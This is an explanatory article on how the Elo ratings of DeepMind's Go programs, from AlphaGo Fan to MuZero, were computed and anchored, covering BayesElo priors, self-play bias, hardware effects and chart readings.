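# Reported Elo ratings of DeepMind's Go programs, from AlphaGo Fan to MuZero

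## The published ratings and what an Elo number means

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever ends with more territory wins. DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory in London, built a series of Go programs under the name AlphaGo. The first version beat a professional player in October 2015, and the last, two years later, learned the game without human examples.

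DeepMind reported the strength of these programs as Elo ratings, which are defined so that the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often each wins. The AlphaGo ratings in the table come from *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017). The three older programs at the bottom are included for scale, and their ratings come from *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016). DeepMind later published Elo charts for two successors, AlphaZero and MuZero.

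| Program | Date | Hardware | Thinking time per move | Elo rating | Best-known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (40-block) | 2017 paper | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5 s | 5,185 | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4 TPUs, one machine | 5 s | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 48 TPUs, many machines | 5 s | 3,739 | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 |
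| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 176 GPUs, many machines | 5 s | 3,144 | Beat Fan Hui 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero network alone | 2017 paper | Not given | No search | 3,055 | Tournament games only |
| Crazy Stone 2015 | 2016 paper | 32 CPUs | 5 s | 1,929 | 6 dan on KGS |
| Pachi 10.99 | 2016 paper | 16 CPUs | 400,000 simulations | 1,298 | 2 dan on KGS |
| GnuGo 3.8 | 2016 paper | 1 CPU | Level 10 | 431 | 5 kyu on KGS |

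GPUs are graphics processors that also run neural networks well, and TPUs are chips Google designed for neural networks. Amateur ranks on KGS, an online Go server, go from kyu grades, where lower numbers are stronger, up to dan grades, where higher numbers are stronger.

### How the versions differ

Every AlphaGo program looks ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones. AlphaGo Fan guides this search with two neural networks, a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that estimates who will win. The program also plays positions out to the end with fast, crude moves and includes the results of these rollouts in its evaluation. The policy network learned first from human expert games and then from games against earlier versions of itself.

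AlphaGo Lee works much like AlphaGo Fan, but its networks are larger. Its value network learned from fast games that the whole program played against itself, whereas AlphaGo Fan's learned from games played by the policy network alone. AlphaGo Master is closer to AlphaGo Zero, with the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm, but it uses AlphaGo Lee's handcrafted input features and rollouts, and its training began from human games. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and uses no rollouts. Its only input is the stones on the board and their recent history, and it uses one network to suggest moves and evaluate positions.

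DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero. The smaller has a network of 20 residual blocks (groups of layers). It trained for 3 days on 4.9 million games of self-play (games against itself) and then beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. The larger has 40 blocks and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. It reached a rating of 5,185 and beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. It is therefore a mistake to quote 5,185 as the level AlphaGo Zero reached in three days.

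The 3,055 rating is for AlphaGo Zero's network playing without search. It chooses the move it rates most probable. This rating is only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan's, and adding search raises it by 2,130 points.

### From a rating gap to a win rate

The standard Elo formula for the chance that player a beats player b is

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_b − R_a)/400)),

where R_a and R_b are the two ratings. AlphaGo Lee stands 3,739 − 3,144 = 595 points above AlphaGo Fan. Ten to the power −595/400 is 0.0326, and 1/1.0326 is 0.968, so the formula predicts that AlphaGo Lee wins about 97% of their games. The gap between AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Lee is 1,119 points, which gives 99.8%, or one loss in about 630 games. AlphaGo Zero's lead of 327 points over AlphaGo Master gives 87%.

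The formula uses only the difference R_b − R_a, so adding 1,000 to every rating in the table would not change any prediction. A rating of 5,185 therefore has no meaning until somebody fixes the rating of at least one player, called the anchor, to set the level for the others. DeepMind's original anchor was Fan Hui, with a rating of 2,908 in the 2016 paper.

Both AlphaGo papers misprint the formula behind these conversions. They give it with the natural exponential, as 1 / (1 + exp(c(R_b − R_a))), and set c = 1/400, which makes the curve much flatter than the base-10 form. To match that form, c would have to be (ln 10)/400, or about 1/174.

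| Gap | Base-10 formula | Formula as printed | What DeepMind reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 76% | 62% | 75% (2017 caption) |
| 230 | 79% | 64% | 79% (2016 caption) |
| 250 | 81% | 65% | 77% of games won, interval 70–82% |
| 327 | 87% | 69% | |
| 595 | 97% | 82% | |
| 1,119 | 99.8% | 94% | |

The 2016 caption matches the base-10 form exactly. The 2017 caption is one point off, which looks like rounding (a true 75% corresponds to 191 points). The row for 250 points is a better test because it uses actual game results. In 2016 the multi-machine AlphaGo was rated 3,140 and the single-machine version 2,890, and the multi-machine version won 77% of the games between them. The base-10 prediction falls inside the 95% confidence interval for that result, while the printed formula's prediction falls well outside it. It seems safe to infer that only the printed formula is wrong and that the ratings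 are ordinary Elo ratings.

### How BayesElo fits the ratings

DeepMind computed its ratings with BayesElo, a free program by Rémi Coulom, who also wrote Crazy Stone. BayesElo searches for the set of ratings that best explains all the game results together, whereas the familiar Elo method raises the winner's rating and lowers the loser's after each game. By Bayes's rule, the probability of a set of ratings given the results is proportional to the probability of the results given those ratings, multiplied by a prior, which is how plausible those ratings were before any games. The program adjusts the ratings step by step until that product stops increasing.

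Fitting all the ratings together matters most when players are far apart in strength. Coulom's *Bayesian Elo Rating* gives a four-player example: A beats B, B draws with C, and C beats D. An older program, Elostat, treats a player's opponents as if they were one opponent of average strength, and it rates B 218 points above C even though their only game was a draw. BayesElo rates C 16 points above B because C drew while moving second.

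The prior is useful when one side wins every game. Without it, the best fit to a 1–0 score is an infinite rating gap, because the result becomes more probable as the gap grows. BayesElo's prior pulls players' ratings towards each other, so it takes many games to establish a large gap. In Coulom's examples, a 1–0 score produces a gap of 82 points and a 10–0 score a gap of 338, which corresponds to an expected score of about 87% in future games. Elostat reports 600 points in both cases.

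Coulom's page describes this pull but doesn't give its default strength. In *The IPON BayesElo mystery solved*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, IWB (2012) quoted the program's help text, which defines the prior as a "number of virtual draws", meaning drawn games that the program adds to the data before fitting. We can infer the default number from the two examples. Assuming the program's usual chess settings (about 33 points for moving first and a draw parameter of about 97) and that the winner always has White, two virtual draws give gaps of about 83 and 337 points. These agree with Coulom's output once each player's rating is rounded, so the default is very probably two virtual draws.

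In *Ordo vs. Bayeselo*, another 2012 thread, Shawul tested three of BayesElo's draw models and found that the program's ratings followed the expected curve with each. Adam Hair recalled in reply that Coulom chose virtual draws over a uniform prior after checking which predicted results better.

A prior of two invented draws has little effect in a long, close match but matters a good deal in a sweep. Several AlphaGo versions are far enough apart in strength that sweeps are the normal result. If AlphaGo Master's true win rate against AlphaGo Lee is 99.84%, a 100-game match between them ends 100–0 about 85% of the time (0.9984 to the power 100). A true gap of 1,500 points would usually produce the same score, so a 100–0 result does not show which gap is the true one. The fitted gap then depends on the prior, the number of games and any opponents rated between the two programs. The evaluation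 sections of both AlphaGo papers name BayesElo but do not give the prior setting.

### How goratings.org rates professionals

Fan Hui's rating of 2,908 came from goratings.org, a public rating list of professional Go players. *Rémi Coulom's Home Page* lists it among the sites Coulom hosts. Coulom rates professionals with a method that lets strength change over time, not with BayesElo, because a person's strength, unlike a program's, changes from one year to the next.

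*Whole-History Rating* (Coulom, 2008) describes a system in which each player has a separate rating for every day on which they played. The win probability on each day follows the usual Elo formula. Between days, a player's rating may drift at random, with variance proportional to the time elapsed, so a change of several hundred points is considered very unlikely over a week but not over ten years. The algorithm finds the most probable rating history for all players at once. BayesElo is the special case in which no drift is allowed.

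One consequence is that new games change old ratings. Suppose two newcomers, A and B, play each other many times and nobody else. Their games show how strong they are relative to each other, but not relative to everyone else. If A then does well against established opponents, B must have been strong too. Whole-history rating raises B's past and present ratings, while an ordinary Elo system does not change B's rating until B next plays. In Coulom's test on about 2.3 million games from KGS, whole-history rating picked the winner 55.8% of the time, against 55.7% for BayesElo and 55.1% for basic Elo. The margins are small, partly because the server pairs players of similar strength. The rating drift that gave the best predictions was also small, with a variance of 14 squared Elo points per day, or a standard deviation of about 71 points over a year.

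A goratings.org rating copied into a paper reflects the games in the database when it was copied. Posting as Rémi on the forum Life in 19x19 in 2015, Coulom explained that the results come from the collection at go4go.net and that newcomers start with a weak prior of 2,000. Another member, John Fairbairn, objected that the rating curve for the Korean champion Lee Changho looked too low around 1990, when Lee won 78 games and lost 12. Coulom's database had 11 of those 90 games, and Lee had won 6 of them.

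The overall level of the list also changes. When the site went online in July 2015, Park Jungwhan led it with 2,680. By the time DeepMind submitted its first paper that November, Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional based in Europe, stood at 2,908. Fan Hui had surely not become stronger than the world's top player, so the whole list almost certainly moved up in between, though this is an inference. Coulom warned in the same 2015 discussion that comparing today's ratings with those of the past is "not very meaningful" unless a player of fixed strength, such as a machine, anchors them.

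Ratings can drift even when all the players are programs. Coulom (2021), in *CGOS rating has drifted a lot*, reported an example from a server where Go programs play one another. A new version of Crazy Stone was beating the version from three years earlier in almost every game, yet had a lower rating. Coulom suspected that strong programs had been losing on time to weak ones.

### A rating belongs to a program on given hardware

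A Go program that searches more positions before each move plays better, so its rating depends on the hardware and the time per move as well as on the software. Silver and colleagues measured the effect of hardware in 2016 by running the same AlphaGo on different machines at 2 seconds per move. The table shows the single-machine runs with 40 search threads, followed by the multi-machine runs.

| GPUs | CPUs | Search threads | Elo rating | Gain over previous row |
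|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 40 | 2,181 | |
| 2 | 48 | 40 | 2,738 | 557 |
| 4 | 48 | 40 | 2,850 | 112 |
| 8 | 48 | 40 | 2,890 | 40 |
| 64 | 428 | 12 | 2,937 | 47 |
| 112 | 764 | 24 | 3,079 | 142 |
| 176 | 1,202 | 40 | 3,140 | 61 |
| 280 | 1,920 | 64 | 3,168 | 28 |

The 1-GPU and 280-GPU versions differ by 987 points, more than the gap between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee, and all of the difference comes from hardware and its configuration. Adding the second GPU accounts for more than half of it. The number of search threads also matters, as the program rates only 2,203 with 8 GPUs and a single thread. The paper's cross-tables list no games between the 1-GPU and 280-GPU versions, so the 987-point difference is inferred from a chain of results through the 8-GPU machine.

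The 176-GPU row is AlphaGo Fan's configuration, rated 3,140 here and 3,144 in the 2017 paper. The ratings of 2,890 and 3,140 also appear in the 2016 paper's main tournament table, where the thinking time is 5 seconds. This is odd because more time should make a program stronger. The 77% match score between the two versions, with the same confidence interval, is also reported for both thinking times. The paper does not explain the repetition, but probably both tables draw on one set of games or one of the captions is wrong.

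The 2017 ratings also depend on thinking time. AlphaGo Zero's rating of 5,185 is for play on 4 TPUs at 5 seconds per move, while the training curves in Silver and colleagues' paper come from games at 0.4 seconds per move. AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 is also for 5 seconds per move, but it had two hours on its clock against Lee Sedol in Seoul.

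## How DeepMind computed the ratings from AlphaGo Fan to AlphaGo Zero

DeepMind linked its Elo scale to human players through AlphaGo Fan's games against Fan Hui and AlphaGo Lee's match against Lee Sedol. The ratings of AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are based on games between programs. The table lists the main rating gaps and the published result relevant to each. The last column gives the exact 95% confidence interval for the win rate, converted to Elo points.

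| Gap | In the ratings | Published result | Gap the result implies | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan over Fan Hui | 232 | 8–2 | 241 | −39 to +635 |
| AlphaGo Lee over Lee Sedol | about 221 | 4–1 | 241 | −161 to +918 |
| AlphaGo Master over AlphaGo Lee | 1,119 | None | | |
| AlphaGo Zero over AlphaGo Master | 327 | 89–11 | 363 | +254 to +490 |

### Ten games against Fan Hui

For the 2016 paper, Silver and colleagues ran an internal tournament between versions of AlphaGo and five other programs: Crazy Stone, Zen, Pachi, Fuego and GnuGo. Each program had at most 5 seconds per move. AlphaGo on a single machine won 494 of its 495 games against the others, which shows that it was much stronger but not by how much. The team also entered Crazy Stone, Zen and Pachi as separate players with four handicap stones, which are extra stones placed on the board before play starts. AlphaGo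 won 77%, 86% and 99% of these games, respectively. The team described the handicap games as a greater challenge for AlphaGo, and they also help the rating fit. Crazy Stone with four stones rates 2,526, between ordinary Crazy Stone at 1,929 and single-machine AlphaGo at 2,890.

These games determine only the rating differences between programs. To set the ratings themselves, DeepMind fixed Fan Hui's rating at 2,908 and added the ten games he played against the multi-machine AlphaGo in October 2015. AlphaGo won the five formal games 5–0, with an hour per player plus three overtime periods of 30 seconds. It won the five informal games, which had only the overtime periods, 3–2. Each side played Black five times, so the advantage of playing one colour largely cancels out.

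AlphaGo's 8 wins and 2 losses are odds of 4 to 1, which correspond to a gap of 400 × log10(4) = 241 points and a rating of 2,908 + 241 = 3,149. The published rating is 3,140, and BayesElo's prior could account for the nine-point difference. If we add one virtual draw to the ten games and keep the chess settings assumed earlier, the fitted gap is about 232 points, the same as the published one. The default of two virtual draws would supply one here if each player contributed one and the program spread it over that player's opponents, since AlphaGo was Fan Hui's only opponent. This suggests that DeepMind ran the program close to its defaults, although other settings could give the same number. The 2017 paper gives AlphaGo Fan 3,144 and does not explain the extra four points.

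Because Fan Hui played nobody else in the tournament, these ten games set the level of every program's rating, including GnuGo's. If AlphaGo had won one more game, its lead over Fan Hui would have been 382 points and every rating about 140 points higher; with one fewer win, its lead would have been 147 points and every rating about 95 points lower. The 95% interval for 8 wins in 10 corresponds to a rating for AlphaGo Fan between about 2,870, slightly below Fan Hui's, and about 3,540. Any error in Fan Hui's own rating would add to this uncertainty.

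The result also depends on pooling the two kinds of game. The informal games alone imply a gap of 70 points and a rating of 2,978, while the formal games alone set no upper limit. DeepMind ignored the difference in time controls and called the comparison approximate. The informal games were closer to tournament conditions but still allowed up to 30 seconds per move instead of 5.

### The 4,500 chart

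The first chart to include AlphaGo Lee gave it a much higher rating than the one used today. David Silver of DeepMind showed the chart in a lecture at University College London in March 2016, soon after the match in Seoul. It put AlphaGo Lee near 4,500, about 1,360 points above the version that had played Fan Hui. A warning on the slide said that the ratings came from self-play. A photograph of the slide reached the Go forum Life in 19x19, where members argued over it in *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!* (2016).

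The 2017 paper rates AlphaGo Lee at 3,739, about 760 points lower, and reduces its lead over AlphaGo Fan to 595. Silver and colleagues say they included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol because the ratings would otherwise be "unrealistically high due to self-play bias".

### Why related programs exaggerate gaps

Self-play bias arises because versions of one program choose their moves similarly. The stronger version considers most of what the weaker one considers and reads a little further, so it wins very consistently. Both versions may also share a weakness that neither can exploit but an outsider can. Training adds to the effect. In an online session in October 2017, David Silver wrote in answer to a question about handicap games that AlphaGo is "specially good at defeating weaker versions of itself" because it learns by self-play.

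The clearest measurements come from the program Pachi. Baudiš and Gailly (2012), in *PACHI*, measured how much their program gained from more computing power, both against itself and against Fuego, which uses different algorithms. Going from one processor core to two added 380 points in self-play but only 150 against Fuego. Going from 2 machines to 128 added 340 points in self-play and 200 against Fuego. In *Pachi* (2011), the slides for their conference talk, they had already asked other researchers to avoid self-play experiments.

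Petr Baudiš (pasky on Life in 19x19) applied this to the 4,500 chart. He wrote that a 75% win rate in self-play often shrinks to 52% against an outside program, which reduces the Elo gap from 191 points to 14. He expected a smaller effect in very strong programs but had no data on them.

DeepMind's 2016 tournament contains a similar case, although the paper does not point it out. One version of AlphaGo had no value network and judged positions by rollouts alone. The next table compares it with the full program.

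| Opponent | Full AlphaGo won | Rollout-only version won | Implied gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each other | 95% | 5% | 511 |
| Crazy Stone with four stones | 77% | 53% | 189 |
| Zen with four stones | 86% | 67% | 192 |

The gap measured directly is more than two and a half times the gap measured through either outside program. Handicap may explain part of this difference, because AlphaGo's value network learned from games without handicap, so the full program may play below its usual strength in handicap positions.

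Direct games can also make a gap look smaller than games against a third program do. The rollout-only version won 61% of its games against a version with the value network and no rollouts, which implies a gap of 78 points. Against ordinary Crazy Stone, the rollout-only version won 98% and the value-network version 74%, which implies a gap of about 494 points. Elo ratings assume transitivity, meaning that results against a third player should agree with results between the first two, so no set of ratings can reproduce all three of these win rates. BayesElo gave the rollout-only version 2,416 and the value-network version 2,177, a gap of 239 points that lies between the two estimates.

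Gains in self-play can also carry over to human opponents. In a message that appeared in the forum discussion, Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's lead programmers, reported that Crazy Stone and Zen had each become at least "80% stronger" after adding a policy network, apparently meaning that they won 80% of games against their older versions. Both had also risen one rank against people on KGS. An 80% win rate corresponds to a difference of 241 Elo points, and DeepMind's 2016 paper equates one KGS dan rank with roughly 230, so the self-play gain carried over almost in full. Huang still agreed that people should be cautious about self-play results.

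The bias can be much larger when a rating is the sum of many small steps. In 2018 chut asked in *What is the Elo scale used by Leela Zero?* why Leela Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaGo Zero's method, had a rating near 12,000 when AlphaGo Master's was about 4,700. Part of the reason is that Leela Zero's scale sets random play at zero. Another member, Uberdude, used test matches against a fixed version of a rival program, ELF, to work out how much of the recent growth was real. Between early May and the end of July, Leela Zero's rating rose by 1,114 points. ELF had not changed, but its rating calculated from those matches rose by 882, so Leela Zero had gained only about 232 points on ELF, about a fifth of the official figure. One new network had a higher rating than an earlier one but scored worse against ELF.

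Luck also inflated Leela Zero's ratings. A new network replaced the old one if it won at least 55% of a 400-game match, and a network of equal strength does that about once in 39 attempts. Its rating then rises by about 35 points even though it is no stronger. AlphaGo Zero's training used a similar test, but DeepMind took the rating of 5,185 from a separate tournament instead of adding up the gains from each promotion. This source of inflation should therefore not affect that rating, although the bias between related programs still can.

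### Five games against Lee Sedol

Lee Sedol's result gives a rough check on the 4,500 chart. A forum member, dfan, reported that Lee's goratings.org rating was 3,518 at the time, so 4,500 would put AlphaGo Lee nearly 1,000 points above him. At a gap of 1,000 points, the program would win each game with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−2.5)) = 0.9968 and all five with probability 0.9968^5 = 0.984. AlphaGo lost the fourth game, although at that gap its chance of losing at least one of the five was about 1.6%.

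Uberdude (2016), in *DeepMind give AlphaGo strength graph, and it will shock you!*, made the same kind of calculation for a rating of 4,000. With Lee Sedol at 3,500, a program with that rating would have about a 78% chance of winning 5–0, and Uberdude concluded that AlphaGo did not look like 4,000, let alone 4,500. The conclusion is too strong for 4,000, since a program with that rating would still fail to win 5–0 about 22% of the time. Uberdude also pointed out that AlphaGo lost through one bad move and poor play after it, so a version without that fault might deserve a very high rating, but the rating of AlphaGo Lee itself has to include its mistakes.

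AlphaGo Lee's match against Lee Sedol was too short to give a precise rating. The 4–1 score implies a lead of 241 points, which would put AlphaGo Lee at 3,759 if Lee Sedol was rated 3,518. The published 3,739 is close to this estimate. The 95% interval runs from about 3,360 to 4,440, or from 161 points below Lee Sedol to 918 above him, so 4,500 lies just outside it.

### What went into the 2017 fit

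The 2017 tournament included AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Lee, AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Zero's network without search, all at 5 seconds per move. Silver and colleagues fixed AlphaGo Fan, Crazy Stone, Pachi and GnuGo at their 2016 ratings, added the results of AlphaGo's matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol, and used BayesElo to fit the other ratings. Unlike the 2016 paper, the 2017 paper does not give the number of games between each pair of programs or a cross-table of results. It also does not explain how the fit treated Lee Sedol's rating.

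That last omission matters because the match could lower AlphaGo Lee's rating only if something else held Lee Sedol's rating in place. If his rating had been free to move, BayesElo would have placed him roughly 241 points below AlphaGo Lee, whatever AlphaGo Lee's rating was, and the match would have had almost no effect on the program's rating. DeepMind therefore very probably fixed his rating at or near its goratings.org value, which fits the published gap of about 221 points. The Fan Hui match could not lower AlphaGo Lee's rating, because DeepMind had already fixed AlphaGo Fan's. If this is right, the five games in Seoul are the only human results holding down AlphaGo Lee's rating.

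The correction for self-play bias depends on how many games between programs DeepMind included in the fit, because enough of them would outweigh the five games against Lee Sedol. Suppose DeepMind fixed Lee Sedol's rating at 3,518 and AlphaGo Lee also beat AlphaGo Fan 100–0. Without the prior, the best-fitting rating for AlphaGo Lee would be about 4,000. For the fit to give the reported 3,739, AlphaGo Fan would have to win about three of the 100 games. The real match may have been shorter or the prior may have had more influence, but we cannot tell which without the game counts.

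### The gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master

The 1,119-point gap between these two programs is the least certain part of the scale. At that gap, AlphaGo Lee should win about one game in 630, so it would probably win none in a tournament of ordinary length. A clean sweep gives only a lower limit on the gap. At the 95% level, 100 straight wins rule out gaps below about 570 points, and 1,000 straight wins rule out gaps below about 970. Showing that the gap is at least 1,119 points would take roughly 2,300 straight wins.

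When one program wins every game, the gap that BayesElo fits also grows with the number of games. Doubling the length of an already long sweep adds about 110 to 120 points, even though neither program has changed. The paper does not report how many games DeepMind chose to play, so we can't say how much of the 1,119 points comes from that number.

An opponent of intermediate strength would make the rating gap easier to estimate, because each program could win some games against it and lose others. The 2016 tournament included handicap entries for this purpose, but the 2017 paper lists no player between AlphaGo Lee (3,739) and AlphaGo Master (4,858). Games against humans do not link the two programs either, since the paper does not name AlphaGo Master's 60 online wins among the results it added to the fit.

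This gap could be too small or too large, because the prior tends to shrink large gaps and self-play bias tends to widen them. The chart that put AlphaGo Lee near 4,500 shows that self-play bias can amount to hundreds of points. Any error in the gap also affects AlphaGo Zero's rating, which depends mainly on its games against AlphaGo Master.

### AlphaGo Zero's match against AlphaGo Master

The gap between the top two programs, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master, has better support. Apart from the tournament, DeepMind played a 100-game match between the 40-block AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master under the conditions of the Seoul match, with two hours per player and three overtime periods of 60 seconds. AlphaGo Zero won 89–11, which implies a gap of 400 × log10(89/11) = 363 points, compared with 327 in the ratings. A 327-point gap corresponds to about 87 wins in 100, and the 95% interval for the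 match is 254 to 490 points, so the match result agrees well with the ratings despite the very different thinking times.

The agreement supports the 327 points as a measure of how these two programs perform against each other. Because the programs are closely related, the gap could well be smaller if measured against an unrelated opponent. The match result also depends only on the difference between the ratings, so it can't be used to check whether 4,858 and 5,185 are both too high or too low.

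## Placing AlphaZero and MuZero on the scale and drawing a trend

AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, applies AlphaGo Zero's method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well as Go. DeepMind showed AlphaZero's Go strength as a curve on an Elo chart and reported one match result, but did not state a rating.

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) made the curve by running a tournament at 1 second per move between AlphaZero's checkpoints (copies saved during training) and one baseline program, AlphaGo Lee. They fixed AlphaGo Lee at its published rating of 3,739 and fitted the other ratings with BayesElo.

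AlphaGo Lee is a useful anchor only while it can still win some games against AlphaZero. AlphaZero overtook it less than a quarter of the way through training, and later checkpoints must have beaten it almost every time. The upper part of the curve therefore depends mostly on games between versions of AlphaZero, where self-play bias can exaggerate the gains.

The difference in thinking time is another difficulty. AlphaGo Lee's rating of 3,739 is for 5 seconds per move, but in this tournament it had 1 second. A value read off the chart is therefore AlphaZero's 5-second rating only if both programs gain equally from the extra time. The error could be large. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a paper on an open reimplementation of AlphaZero, reports a gain of about 200 points for each doubling of search, even in the finished program. Going from 1 second to 5 is 2.3 doublings, or about 460 points at that rate,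 but AlphaGo Lee may gain much more or much less.

### Two dates for overtaking AlphaGo Lee

The 2017 preprint and the journal version of the AlphaZero paper differ on when AlphaZero overtook AlphaGo Lee. The preprint gives 8 hours and 165,000 training steps. The journal version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al., 2018), gives 30 hours and 74,000 steps. DeepMind's announcement (2018) also gives 30 hours.

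The two papers very probably describe different training runs. Both runs lasted 700,000 steps, but the earlier one took 34 hours (about 20,600 steps an hour) and the later one took 13 days (about 2,200). The time each run took to pass AlphaGo Lee roughly fits its speed. The later run trained the network on 16 chips instead of 64, which explains part of the slowdown. Both runs used 5,000 chips to generate games, so the later one probably produced many more games per step, which may be why it needed fewer steps to pass AlphaGo Lee. A citation of "8 hours" should therefore name the preprint.

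### The opponent was the 20-block AlphaGo Zero

AlphaZero's final opponent in Go was the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, not the 40-block program rated 5,185. The journal paper calls it the "previously published version", which is easy to misread. On the forum Life in 19x19, Uberdude (2018), in *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, identified the version by its 700,000 training steps, compared with 3.1 million for the 40-block version. According to a footnote in the preprint, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero eventually trained for 100 times as long as AlphaZero took to pass AlphaGo Lee, and the team did not reproduce that effort.

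The match results are close to each other despite different time limits:

- In the preprint, AlphaZero won 60–40 at one minute per move. This implies a lead of 400 × log10(60/40) = 70 points, with a 95% interval from −2 to +145.
- In the journal paper, AlphaZero won 61% of games at three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. This implies 400 × log10(0.61/0.39) = 78 points. The main text does not give the number of Go games. If it was 1,000, as in the chess match, the interval would run from about +56 to +100.

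To turn this lead into a rating, we need the rating of the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind never gave as a number. Uberdude read it as about 4,350 from the 2017 AlphaGo Zero chart. Combining this estimate with the match results gives AlphaZero a rating of 4,420 or 4,428, at least 430 points below AlphaGo Master. Uberdude rounded AlphaZero's rating up to about 4,500 and also concluded that it was weaker than AlphaGo Master.

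AlphaZero's own chart leads to a very different estimate. A Life in 19x19 member read the chart as showing 4,884 for the 20-block AlphaGo Zero and 4,980 for AlphaZero in another thread, *MuZero beats AlphaZero*. That would put AlphaZero 122 points above AlphaGo Master. The table compares the readings, none of which is an official DeepMind figure.

| Program | From the 2017 AlphaGo Zero chart | From the AlphaZero chart | From the MuZero chart |
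|---|---|---|---|
| 20-block AlphaGo Zero | about 4,350 | 4,884 | |
| AlphaZero | 4,420–4,428, by adding the match results | 4,980 | 4,987 |
| MuZero | | | 5,161 |

The two routes give AlphaZero a similar lead over the 20-block AlphaGo Zero, 70 to 78 points from the matches and 96 from the chart. But the ratings they give each program differ by more than 500 points. Part of that difference may come from thinking time, since the 2017 training curve used 0.4 seconds per move and the AlphaZero chart used 1 second. Self-play bias could account for some of the rest.

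DeepMind (2017) reported that the 20-block program beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. This favours the higher level, but only weakly, because the programs had far more time in the match than in the games behind either chart. If the program's rating was 4,350, it led AlphaGo Lee by 611 points and had about a 97.1% chance of winning each game, so a 100–0 score would occur about 5% of the time (0.971 to the power 100). At 4,884, the lead is 1,145 points and a sweep would occur about 87% of the time. The published results do not show whether AlphaZero or AlphaGo Master was stronger, because DeepMind reported no games between them.

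Secondary tables nevertheless give AlphaZero a single rating, usually 4,430 or 5,018. The 4,430 is an estimate and roughly matches the sum of 4,350 and 78. The 5,018 appears neither in the preprint nor in the main text of the journal paper, but it is within 40 points of the chart readings, so somebody probably took it from a chart. The lecture slides *AlphaZero Results* (McAllester, 2020) give a rating of "over 5000", but they describe the 40-block version of the similarly named AlphaGo Zero.

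### MuZero's rating depends on AlphaZero's

AlphaZero searches using the exact rules of the game, while MuZero searches with a learned model and uses the rules only to determine the legal moves in the current position. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) rated MuZero in a tournament between its checkpoints and AlphaZero. MuZero ran 800 simulations (passes through its search tree) per move, and AlphaZero had the equivalent time, 0.1 seconds. The team fixed AlphaZero's rating at its previously published level.

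Schrittwieser and colleagues say that MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero in Go, but in their abstract they say only that it matched AlphaZero. DeepMind (2020) also described the result as "matching". The paper's text gives no Go rating for either program, but the paper comes with a data file for its charts, which is a better source than values read off the picture. The forum member's readings of 5,161 and 4,987 imply a 174-point lead for MuZero, or a win rate of about 73%.

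The same member noticed that AlphaZero's level was almost identical in the AlphaZero and MuZero charts, and took this as a sign that both scales were accurate. The scales may be accurate, but the similarity does not confirm AlphaZero's strength, because the MuZero team took AlphaZero's rating from the earlier work. Any error in that rating therefore carries over to MuZero's. The team also applied a rating measured at 1 second per move to a program playing at 0.1 seconds per move.

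MuZero's lead also depends on thinking time. According to the forum member's reading of another chart in the paper, MuZero is ahead from 0.1 to 20 seconds per move and AlphaZero is ahead from 20 to 50 seconds. Another member, lightvector, explained that small errors in MuZero's learned model build up as it looks further ahead, whereas AlphaZero always works from the exact position. A single rating for each program is therefore not enough to rank them at every time limit.

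The MuZero paper gives the Elo formula with powers of ten, while the AlphaZero preprint repeats the misprint from the AlphaGo papers. The MuZero version supports the inference that DeepMind used ordinary Elo ratings throughout.

### The trend from 2015 to 2017

AlphaGo's published rating rose from 3,144 in October 2015 to 5,185 in October 2017, a gain of 2,041 points, or about 85 a month. The next table shows what changed over that period.

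| Program | Date | Rating | Gain per month since previous | Playing hardware | Training data | Main link to the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | October 2015 | 3,144 | | 176 GPUs | Human games, then self-play | Ten games against Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Lee | March 2016 | 3,739 | 119 | 48 TPUs | Human games, then self-play | Five games against Lee Sedol |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 112 | 4 TPUs | Human games, then self-play | Games between programs |
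| AlphaGo Zero (40-block) | October 2017 | 5,185 | 36 | 4 TPUs | Self-play only | Games between programs |

The apparent sharp slowdown at the end may be due to the dates used. The last point is dated October 2017, when the AlphaGo Zero paper appeared, but DeepMind had submitted the paper in April. If the 40-block program already existed by then, the last gain took three months instead of nine, or 109 points a month, and the line becomes almost straight. The slope also depends heavily on the poorly measured gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, which accounts for 1,119 of the 2,041 points.

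AlphaZero and MuZero fall below this line. At 85 points a month, it would reach about 6,400 by the journal version of the AlphaZero paper in December 2018 and about 7,300 by the MuZero preprint in November 2019. Even the highest chart readings for the two programs are below AlphaGo Zero's 5,185. DeepMind was no longer trying to build the strongest possible Go program, so the lower ratings do not show that progress in Go had stopped. It used AlphaZero to test whether one method could learn three games, and MuZero to test whether a program could plan without being given the rules. MuZero's network had 16 blocks, compared with 40 in the strongest AlphaGo Zero. The new charts also used different baselines and shorter thinking times, so a single line through all the points would mix several kinds of measurement.

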